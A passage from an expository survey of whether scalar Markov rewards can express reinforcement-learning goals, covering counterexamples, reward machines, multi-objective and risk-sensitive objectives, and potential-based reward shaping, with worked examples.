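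If Alice named only the best policy, the others would remain unranked. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. An instruction to reach the goal as quickly as possible leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start forever.

They therefore let Alice describe a task in three richer ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher return than every policy outside the set. A strict standard also requires the acceptable policies to tie for the highest return, while a looser one lets their returns differ. She can rank policies, perhaps as great, good and bad, and leave some unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She could say, for example, that Bob should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or at least get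 to a subgoal within twenty.

For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. One example is a grid task in which Alice wants Bob to always move in the same direction and accepts any of the four.

The original theorem is only that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho later restated it informally for sets of acceptable policies, saying that every finite environment has such a set that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because an environment with one state and two actions has only two policies, and a reward can express any choice Alice makes between them. If she accepts one policy, she can give its action a reward of 1 and the other action 0. If she accepts both, she can give the two actions equal rewards.

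### Different actions by day and by night

The clearest counterexample has only two states, Day and Night. They alternate whatever the agent does, starting with Day, and each offers actions 1 and 2. Policy 12 takes action 1 by day and action 2 by night, and policies 11, 21 and 22 are named the same way. Alice wants the agent to act differently by day and by night, so she accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

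Let d(i) be the reward for action i by day and n(j) the reward for action j by night. Policy ij receives d(i), n(j), d(i), n(j) and so on, so its return is

V(ij) = [d(i) + γn(j)] / (1 − γ²)

The two acceptable policies together use each action once by day and once by night. So do the two unacceptable policies. Their returns therefore have the same sum:

V(12) + V(21) = [d(1) + d(2) + γn(1) + γn(2)] / (1 − γ²) = V(11) + V(22)

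If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the sum on the left would be larger. Therefore, no Markov reward can express this task, even under the looser standard. The same argument applies if Alice ranks two-step trajectories instead of policies.

Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help. This is because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without its return ever falling. If the first policy is acceptable, every policy along the way must be acceptable too, because it is at least as good. So an agent must be able to get from any acceptable policy to any other through single changes, without passing through an unacceptable one. Policies 12 and 21 differ in both states, and the only policies between them are 11 and 22, which Alice rejects.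 The task of moving in one direction also fails because any two of its four acceptable policies differ in every cell.

A connected set can still fail under the strict standard. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except 22. If 11, 12 and 21 have equal returns, then by the equation above, 22 must have the same return. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 meets the looser standard. With γ = 0.5, policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 then have returns of 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.

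Alice's original request is coherent and easy to state, but no reward on the given states can express it. The best action at night depends on what the agent did during the day, which the state does not record. Bowling and colleagues show that the request violates temporal γ-indifference.

### Preferences about states the agent never reaches

The other counterexample, which Bowling and colleagues call the steady-state type, also has two states and two actions. If the agent takes action 2 in the first state, it never reaches the second. Alice accepts only policy 21, which would take action 1 in the second state, and rejects 22, which would take action 2 there. Both policies produce the same experience and rewards, so no reward function can give 21 the higher return.

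Bowling and colleagues reply that the task ranks one policy above another even though both produce the same lottery over histories. The counterexample therefore conflicts with their rule for comparing policies before any of the five axioms is applied.

This reply is convincing if goals concern only what happens. Alice might still care about what an agent would do in an emergency that never arises. But if she thinks there is even a small chance of the emergency, she can include that chance in her model of the environment. A reward for the right response would then give the better policy a higher return. The counterexample matters only when she is certain the agent will never reach the state and still cares what it would do there.

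### How to find a reward, or show that none exists

For any policy, Alice can calculate how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later occasions weighted less according to the discount factor. The policy's return is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the matching reward. The procedure for finding a reward can therefore turn her requirements into linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards, which a computer can solve efficiently by linear programming.

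Comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one could take far too long. Ten states with three actions each give 59,049 policies, but only 20 of them differ from any given policy in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call the unacceptable policies that are one such change away from an acceptable policy the "fringe". They prove that it is enough to make every acceptable policy better than every fringe policy. This is because any series of improvements from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one must include a fringe policy, which is at least as good as the policy the series started from.

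The program searches for rewards that maximize the gap between the acceptable policies and the fringe. In the Day and Night example, the fringe consists of 11 and 22. If 12 beats 11 and 21 beats 22, each by at least ε, then V(12) + V(21) exceeds V(11) + V(22) by at least 2ε. But the two sums are equal, so ε cannot be positive, and the procedure returns that no reward exists.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's description, but the description can be enormous. A complete ordering of policies, for example, must mention every policy. The method also requires rewards that can take any numerical value. If each reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function matches a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

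Alice may also need to know which environment Bob will face. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which Bob goes from the start to one of two locations at random. In both, Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in the first location and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 keeps Bob where he is and action 2 moves him to the other location, so Alice should reward being in the first location. The other environment swaps the effects of the actions, so she should reward being in the second location. No reward that depends only on Bob's location works in both environments, but a reward of 1 for each correct action would. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist even when rewards can depend on actions, but they do not prove it.

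They also tested how often no reward can express a randomly chosen task. Their default environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies in each set, and ran the procedure under both standards.

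In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward. More tasks were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets of policies grew larger and the policies in them became less alike, although Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside specially constructed examples. It provides little evidence of how common they are in practice, because a random collection of policies is unlikely to match anything a person would want.

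A second experiment used the grid with the fire and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. Every move had a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which chose safe moves next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm 50 times, each time for 250 ten-step episodes. With the rewards from their procedure, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy ended up slightly different on average. The usual rewards describe a less cautious task, so this difference doesn't make them worse. The procedure also had a large advantage, because its input included the policies Alice accepted.

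### Adding memory to the state

One response to these failures is to use more than one reward signal. In the Day and Night example, one signal could reward action 1 and another action 2, and only the acceptable policies would receive reward from both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives exact conditions under which one or several Markov rewards can express a set of acceptable policies.

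Another response is to keep a single reward and include the relevant history in the state, as Pitis describes. Suppose the state also records the agent's last action, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its new action differs from the last one. Policies 12 and 21 earn nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so their return is γ/(1 − γ). Policies 11 and 22 earn nothing. The environment now has five states instead of two: the first day, which has no previous action, and a day and a night for each of the two possible previous actions.

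According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simple construction of this kind resolves the counterexample. The 2021 theorem still holds because it concerns rewards on a fixed set of states, but it leaves open whether the same task has a Markov reward on a larger set. Memory of past events does not help with the steady-state example, because both policies produce the same past.

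The general idea predates this debate. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) considers an agent that is rewarded only the first time a condition is true. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) expresses conditions on the past as logical formulas and converts each formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states that change in response to events. Combining these internal states with the environment's states makes the reward Markov again.

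*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) specifies the reward directly with a finite automaton, called a reward machine, that tracks the agent's progress and sets the reward accordingly. In one example, the agent must collect coffee and then deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations.

A simpler task is to visit A and then B. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with A at one end, B at the other and the agent starting in the middle. A reward that depends only on the latest move is the same for entering B whether or not the agent has visited A. The agent also needs to move from the middle to A the first time and to B the second time, but a policy that depends only on the current cell always gives the same move there.

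A reward machine for this task needs two working states and a final one:

| Progress so far | Event | New progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A not visited | Agent enters A | A visited | 0 |
| A not visited | Anything else | No change | 0 |
| A visited | Agent enters B | Finished | 1 |
| A visited | Anything else | No change | 0 |

The agent now chooses its action based on both its cell and its progress. From the middle, it goes towards A if it has not visited A and towards B if it has. With γ = 0.9, the middle cell has a value of 1 after a visit to A, because the next move earns the reward. Cell A has a value of 0.9 at that stage, and the middle cell has a value of 0.81 at the start. These values satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation, so standard algorithms can learn them.

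The drawback is that the agent must learn about more situations. Three cells and two stages of progress give six combinations, although only four can occur before this task ends. In general, the number of combinations is the number of environment states times the number of machine states, and the number of machine states can grow quickly. If the agent has to visit ten places in any order, the machine must distinguish 1,024 sets of places already visited. The designer also has to decide which events matter, and something has to detect them.

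Learning need not slow down in proportion, because the agent can use the machine's structure. Suppose it moves from the middle to B before visiting A. It earns nothing, but it can tell from the machine's rules that the same move would have earned 1 after a visit to A, so it learns about both stages from one move. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these imagined cases counterfactual experiences, and they found that methods that use the structure of reward machines learned from less experience across several tasks.

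*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) avoids similar repetition by learning how the environment works separately from how the automaton works. In the corridor, a step from the middle towards B leads to B whether or not the agent has visited A. A learner that separates the two parts has to learn this only once, rather than once for each combination of position and automaton state.

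### Tasks that need unlimited memory

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can separate. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. A reward machine cannot count without limit. Suppose the agent must visit A any number of times and then visit B the same number of times. Because the machine has finitely many states, two different numbers of visits to A will leave it in the same state. It must then treat the two cases identically, although they require different numbers of visits to B.

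*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends reward machines with counters. Two counters of unlimited size are enough to simulate any computer program, but their values can become very large. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a stack, a form of memory in which the most recently added item is removed first. This suits tasks in which the agent must retrace its steps in reverse, such as finding treasure in a maze and returning by the same route. Pushdown reward machines cover the deterministic context-free languages, which include many patterns with nested or matching parts.

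The stack can also make the state space very large. If it holds up to ten moves in four directions, it has 1,398,101 possible contents. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train agents that see only the top few entries. In the maze, the top entry is enough to determine the next step back, and it has only five possible values: the four directions and an empty stack. Hiding the rest does not always preserve the best policy. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether it does, but it requires a limit on the stack's size.

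The experiments compared these approaches in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. The agent that saw only the top entry of the stack learned the task in all three. Agents that saw the whole stack, or the values of a counting automaton, succeeded only in the smallest maze. An agent that used counterfactual experiences with the counting automaton never succeeded. Some of this difference reflects the experimental design, because the counters stored the entire route as one very large number and a time limit ended episodes in which the calculation took too long. On a different task, taken from the counting automata paper, the counterfactual method did about as well as the agent that saw only the top of the stack.

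Varricchione and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn to remember without such a machine. In one task, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then respond to whether each number was odd or even, in reverse order. An agent with a pushdown reward machine performed the task consistently on both a smaller and a larger map. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which can carry information forward in time, got better at the task on the smaller map but did not learn it on the larger one. This result covers one network on one task, so it doesn't establish that agents need a hand-written machine.

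In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) build reward machines from a language designed for checking how software behaves. Its specifications can store numbers and other values, then use them in later conditions. In one experiment, the agent read a number N at A, visited B and C, and then had to make N visits to D. It learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. Counting automata failed above 3 only because Donnelly and colleagues had defined their possible inputs up to 3. A designer could add definitions for larger numbers, so the language is more convenient, but the result doesn't show that counting automata can't do the task.

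Stored values can also give the monitor infinitely many states. Algorithms that keep a separate estimate for each state then lose their usual guarantee of reaching an optimal policy. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this by limiting N. They left open exactly which tasks their language can express.

They also tested what happens when the agent cannot see the monitor's state. With N fixed at 1, agents that could see the monitor's state learned to complete the task within 1,000 episodes, even without extra rewards for partial progress. An earlier system used the same task specification but hid the monitor's state, and its agent did not learn the task reliably. To that agent, the same move to C seemed to lead sometimes towards success and sometimes to failure. A reward that depends on memory can specify such a task correctly, but to choose the right action, the agent also needs access to that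 memory or some way to reconstruct it.

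## Goals with several objectives, constraints or attitudes to risk

Extra memory helps when a goal depends on the past. Other goals are hard to express because they have several parts. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and his co-authors held that a single reward can express such goals. They wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and that it can also represent attitudes to risk. They thought that methods designed for several objectives solve special cases, and that it is better to solve the general problem of maximising a single cumulative reward.

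### Weighted sums and their limits

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is the special case, not the general one. It is a list of rewards with one entry, so an agent that can handle lists can also handle single rewards, but an agent that can handle single rewards may not be able to handle lists. They accept that maximising a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but doubt that it could fully account for others, including social intelligence, which requires an agent to pursue its own aims without losing the cooperation of others.

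Their mathematical objection concerns the weights. Suppose the taxi can take three routes, which score differently for comfort and speed:

| Route | Comfort | Speed | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic road | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ring road | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If comfort has a weight of w and speed a weight of 1 − w, the ring road always scores 4. The scenic road scores 10w and the motorway 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is 5 or more, so no weighting selects the ring road, though many passengers would prefer it. The ring road is on the Pareto front because no other route scores at least as well on both comfort and speed, but it lies in a concave part of the front, where weighted sums cannot select it.

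The example counts against weighted sums but not against scalar rewards in general. The company could reward the taxi at the end of each trip with the lower of its two scores, which would make the ring road the best choice. If comfort and speed build up during the trip, the taxi only needs to keep track of two running totals.

Choosing between the scenic road and the motorway by coin toss gives an average of 5 for comfort and 5 for speed, which beats the ring road on both. A company that cares about averages over many trips should prefer the coin toss, but one that cares about each trip should reject it, because every passenger would get a 0 for either comfort or speed. Much of the dispute depends on whether a goal applies to averages or to individual outcomes.

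### Rules that compare averages

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rules that apply to averages. They start with several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their expected return on each one. They then ask whether a single Markov reward, with the same states and discount factor, can give the same ranking of all policies, including policies that choose actions at random. Four of their rules are:

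| Rule | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first expected return, with the others breaking ties in order |
| Worst case | By the lowest expected return |
| Thresholds | By how many expected returns reach their thresholds |
| Constraint | By the second expected return if the first reaches a threshold, and otherwise by the first |

They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. None of the four rules does, except in degenerate cases, such as a worst-case rule where the same objective always has the lowest return.

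The taxi example shows why no single reward can express the worst-case rule. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the scenic road and the motorway gives averages of 5 and 5, so the rule ranks the toss above both roads, whose lowest scores are 0. But under any single reward, the expected return of the toss is halfway between the returns of the two roads, so it cannot exceed both. Adding memory doesn't help, because the rule violates the independence axiom.

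The general proof uses the discounted counts from the previous section, since every expected return is a weighted sum of them. If two policies have the same return on every objective, the rule must rank them equally, so they must have equal returns under the single reward. If a policy gives every action a positive probability, we can shift its counts slightly in any direction that leaves all the objectives unchanged, and the single reward's return must stay the same. Since that return is a weighted sum of the counts and changes only when some objective changes, it must be a weighted sum of the objectives plus a constant.

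Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

The result for the lexicographic rule depends on allowing random policies. Suppose safety comes first and speed only breaks ties. If deterministic policies that differ in safety always differ by at least 0.1, and speeds differ by at most 50, then a weighted sum ranks these policies correctly whenever it weights safety more than 500 times as much as speed. Random policies can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts, so no weight is large enough for all of them. A designer who only needs to compare a finite list of policies can therefore use a weighted sum, but must know roughly how large the differences are.

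### How a constraint breaks independence

Engineers often treat a secondary concern as a limit instead of giving it a weight. Let r₁ be the taxi's profit for a day and r₂ the energy it has left from its daily allowance. The goal is to maximise expected r₁ while keeping expected r₂ at 0 or above. There are three ways to run the taxi, A, B and C:

| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within the limit? |
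|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 4 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 2 | 0 | Yes |

A is preferred to B because B exceeds the energy limit. Independence requires that A still be preferred when each is mixed equally with C. But C uses little enough energy to offset B's excess, so the mixture of B and C stays within the limit. That mixture earns 2, while the mixture of A and C earns only 0.5, so the preference reverses.

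The goal also violates continuity. A ranks first, C second and B third, but adding even a tiny chance of B to A takes expected r₂ below 0 and makes the lottery worse than C. No lottery between A and B is therefore exactly as good as C, as continuity requires one to be. Bowling and colleagues illustrate both violations with their own small environment, although their continuity example treats one outcome as exceeding the limit, while their independence example needs it to be within the limit.

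A weighted sum can come close. With a reward of r₁ + 2r₂, A scores 1 and both B and C score 2. The even mixture of B and C, which is the best policy within the limit, also scores 2. But choosing B every day scores the same, so a taxi maximizing this reward could do that instead. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Csaba Szepesvári that weighting generally cannot turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

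Whether this counts against the goal or against the axiom depends on what the average covers. If the company runs the taxi for a year, days like C save energy that days like B can use. A limit on the year's total is then a condition on the outcome, which the axioms allow as long as exceeding it is not infinitely bad. If the company tosses the coin only once and it selects B, no saved energy offsets the excess. The plan relies on energy that the taxi would have saved if the coin had landed the other way, so independence seems a reasonable demand in this case.

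### Risk aversion and utility

Someone who prefers 5 for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing is averse to risk. If her utility is the square root of what she receives, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66. Any utility function that flattens out in this way produces risk aversion, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence, permit it. The difficulty is producing such a utility from rewards that arrive one step at a time.

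Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot do this if the discount factor is constant and at least 0.5. They show that if two reward functions rank every possible trajectory in the same order, the return under one must be a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. A graph of one return against the other is therefore a straight line, so it cannot flatten out.

The simplest case has only two kinds of step, with rewards of 0 and 1. Let c be the discounted count of the steps that earn 1, which is also the return. The discounted counts of the two kinds of step add up to 1/(1 − γ). If a designer changes the rewards to a and b, the new return is

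a/(1 − γ) + (b − a)c

This is a straight line in c whatever a and b are, so it can never equal the square root of c.

With more kinds of step, the proof uses trajectories that contain only two of them at a time. If γ is at least 0.5, the discounted count of either kind can take any value between 0 and its maximum, much as a string of binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. The two returns must tie in the same places along all of these ranges, which forces the straight line. With γ = 0.4, there would be gaps, because the count is at least 1 if a step of that kind comes first and at most 0.67 if it doesn't. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the result holds below 0.5, but they point out that engineers typically set γ at 0.9 or more.

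The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including those that are impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each final state, so a reward near the end can represent any function of the return. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to specify such a reward, and that it would not work in a different environment.

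The assumption of a constant discount factor also matters. Suppose the agent can earn 1 or 0 at each step, G is its undiscounted total, and the designer wants it to have a utility of 1 − 2⁻ᴳ. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A Markov reward can produce exactly these values if each success earns 0.5 and halves the weight of everything after it:

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875

Steps that earn nothing have a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. The resulting agent is averse to risk, since it values a certain total of 1 at 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 2 at 0.375. This goal satisfies all five of Bowling and colleagues' axioms. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, who consider functions of a return with constant discounting.

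### Keeping a running total

For most other utilities, the agent has to know how much it has already received. Someone who needs £100 for rent should treat the same bet differently depending on whether she has £20 or £99. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, therefore add a quantity called stock to the state. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced the idea in 2011. The agent begins with a stock that the designer chooses, and each reward updates it:

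new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards in the right proportion to future ones. Without discounting, the stock is the starting amount plus the total reward so far.

If the designer wants to maximise the expected value of some function f of the final stock, and rewards are not discounted, the reward for each step can be f(new stock) − f(old stock). Bowling and colleagues used the same method for rewards that depend on the whole history, but here the stock, a single number, replaces the history.

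Suppose the agent should collect exactly three apples. Each apple adds 1 to the stock, which starts at −3, and f is minus the stock's distance from zero. The first three apples then earn a reward of 1 each, and any further apple earns −1. Starting the stock at −2 makes the target two apples. Because the agent can see its stock, one trained agent can pursue either target. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with any of several specified scores.

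The stock can also be a list of totals. With one total for comfort and another for speed, f can be the lower of the two, and an agent that maximizes the resulting scalar reward takes the ring road. Silver and his co-authors were therefore right that a single reward can represent more than one objective, and not only as a weighted sum, provided the state includes the totals and the goal applies to each outcome.

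Discounting narrows the choice of f, because multiplying the stock by γ must shrink the difference between f and its value at zero by a fixed proportion. Distance from a target meets this condition, but an exponential function does not. Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that if a goal is not the expected value of any function of the final stock, no reward based on the state and the stock can represent it.

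### Penalties for variance and other measures of risk

Some common measures of risk fall outside that limit. Suppose a policy's score is the mean of its total reward minus three times the variance of that total. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1.

| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
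|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best policy depends on the first reward, so an agent whose state does not record that reward cannot follow the policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and write that augmenting the state overcomes it. This is correct if the designer wants only the best policy, because once the state includes the first reward, the designer can give a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite and 0 for anything else.

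In this task, the designer can even reproduce the order of all four policies, for example by making totals of 0, 1 and 2 worth 0, 4 and 2. The policies then score 4, 3, 2 and 1 on average. But under these values a guaranteed total of 1 is better than a guaranteed total of 2, which reverses their order under the original goal.

No other values would fix every such error, because the goal also violates independence. A guaranteed 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed 0 scores 0, so the goal ranks the first higher. Independence requires that this order stay the same when each is mixed equally with a guaranteed 0. The first mixture is an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. The second is still a guaranteed 0, which scores 0, so the order reverses. Nothing the agent remembers can change how the goal ranks these two lotteries.

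Defenders of the axioms could answer that nobody should hold this goal, since it treats a chance of winning 1, with no risk of loss, as worse than nothing. That answer is less convincing for conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst part of a distribution. If we average the worst half, a certain 0 has a value of 0, and an even chance of −1 or 2 has a value of −1. Now suppose we mix each option equally with a certain 2. The first becomes an even chance of 0 or 2, which has a value of 0. The second becomes a one-quarter chance of −1 and a three-quarters chance of 2. Its worst half contains −1 and 2 in equal parts, so its value is 0.5, and it now ranks above the first.

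It is still possible to find the policy with the best worst half. For any policy, the average of the worst half equals the highest value that

−c + 2 × E[min(c + G, 0)]

can reach as the starting stock c varies, where E means the expected value. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore search over starting stocks and solve an expected-utility problem for each one. The right starting stock differs between policies, so no single reward ranks them all correctly. As with the variance penalty, a reward can lead to the best policy without expressing the goal's full ranking.

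*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites a better-known challenge to independence, the Allais paradox. In a common version, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Removing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires the same choice each time. No utility function for money fits both preferences, even if it is highly risk-averse.

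One reply is that money does not fully describe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than losing a bet that was unlikely to win. If the history includes what the person turned down, her preferences can satisfy independence. But the axiom then rules out very little, because a theorist can explain any apparent violation by describing the outcomes in more detail.

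### Goals about what an agent could do

Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what is possible, which they call modal tasks. For example, an agent might be required to always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never has to do so. A modal reward function assigns a number to a state, an action and the environment's transition probabilities. It might give 1 for reaching a target and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot return.

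In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal task, because the transition probabilities are fixed and the designer can work out the modal reward for each state and action. No ordinary reward can express the same modal task in every environment unless the task is vacuous. Skalse and Abate define a vacuous task as one for which some ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment, so this half of their theorem follows directly from the definition.

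Still, many natural instructions are not vacuous. Two buildings might be identical except that the storeroom door in one locks behind whoever enters. The agent should lose a point for entering that storeroom but not the other, and a reward based only on locations and actions cannot make this distinction.

A designer who knows how likely the agent is to need its starting point can include that probability in the environment, as with Alice's emergency. Modal instructions are useful when nobody knows the probability. For example, an agent trained in simulation might be safer in the real world if it avoids states close to danger, because the simulation may underestimate the risk.

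Skalse and Abate think that finding a separate reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should work in environments that are not fully known. They sketch an alternative in which the agent learns how well it could perform a second task, such as returning to the start, and its reward depends on that estimate. They have not tested it. The agent would still receive a single number as its reward at each step, so modal tasks are much more of a problem for fixed reward functions meant to be reused across environments than for scalar reward in general.

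Skalse and Abate claimed in an earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, that these three classes of task disprove the hypothesis. The 2024 paper has a more cautious title and conclusions, which fit the proofs better. The proofs concern Markov rewards on given states and require the reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if a task only specifies one deterministic policy based on the current state, a suitable Markov reward always exists.

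### Values that resist comparison

The philosopher Ruth Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* applies this to goals, using the example of walking on the beach and eating breakfast, which have no obvious common measure. The completeness axiom rules out goals that leave such pairs unranked.

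Choosing between options does not show that an agent has ranked them, though a common reply is that a rational agent must settle its trade-offs because it has to act. Someone with a free hour will either take a walk or eat breakfast, and an observer could find weights to match her choice even if she has no ranking. If she liked the two equally, a slightly longer walk should make her prefer the walk. If neither a slightly longer walk nor a slightly better breakfast would decide the matter, she isn't indifferent between them.

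The reply is stronger if gaps in her ranking could leave her worse off. Suppose she is willing to exchange a long walk for breakfast, and then breakfast for a short walk, which she likes less than the long one. She can avoid ending up worse off by remembering the long walk and refusing anything worse, so the gaps don't force a loss on her, though they do make her choices depend on the past. It therefore seems too strong to say that rationality requires a complete ranking, but a designer who writes down a reward function has supplied one, perhaps without meaning to.

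Giving the agent a separate reward for each objective lets the designer postpone deciding how to trade the objectives off. Vamplew and colleagues point out that people disagree about ethics and change their priorities, so the designer is unlikely to get the trade-offs right the first time. They propose that an agent learn good policies for many possible trade-offs, that an overseer choose among them, and that people review the results and adjust the choice. An agent that receives only the total reward cannot learn this way, because a total of 7 could come from 7 and 0 or from 3 and 4. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, but they think it more practical to build them in.

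Evidence suggests that the weights are hard to get right. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues' review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even the most risk-averse of these functions would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimate drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds do.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward is dangerous. *Reward is enough* describes an agent that develops general intelligence by collecting round pebbles, and they compare this agent to the thought experiment in which a machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. This part of their case is weaker, because a list of rewards can leave out safety just as easily as a single reward. The more persuasive point is that separate rewards make a bad trade-off easier to find and correct.

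One of their own examples shows that a designer can postpone choosing between objectives only until the system has to act. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. If there is time, the system can ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once, and whatever it does will favour some of these concerns over others.

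## Many reward functions for one goal, and what is physical in a machine

A designer who has decided how to trade off every concern still has many reward functions to choose from, because different numbers can express the same goal. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 7 for picking up a can. It should collect cans if everything else it could do earns 0, but leave them alone if everything else earns 10. The 7 affects what the robot should do only in combination with the other rewards and the rule for adding them up.

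### Changing the scale and the zero point

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the three-state example, if a designer replaced the rewards of 1 and 2 with 100 and 200, going right would still be better whenever γ is above 0.5.

Adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking of policies only in some tasks. If a task never ends and γ is a fixed number below 1, adding k to each reward adds k/(1 − γ) to every return, so the ranking stays the same. If the task can end, a positive constant also rewards the agent for continuing. A robot that gets −1 for every step in a maze does best to leave quickly. Adding 2 to each reward gives it +1 per step, so without discounting it does best to stay inside forever.

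### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise learn slowly, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row. Each move between them gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than it would get by reaching the goal.

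Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this trap. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Every move from s to s′ then earns an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now brings an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

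To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses over n moves:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

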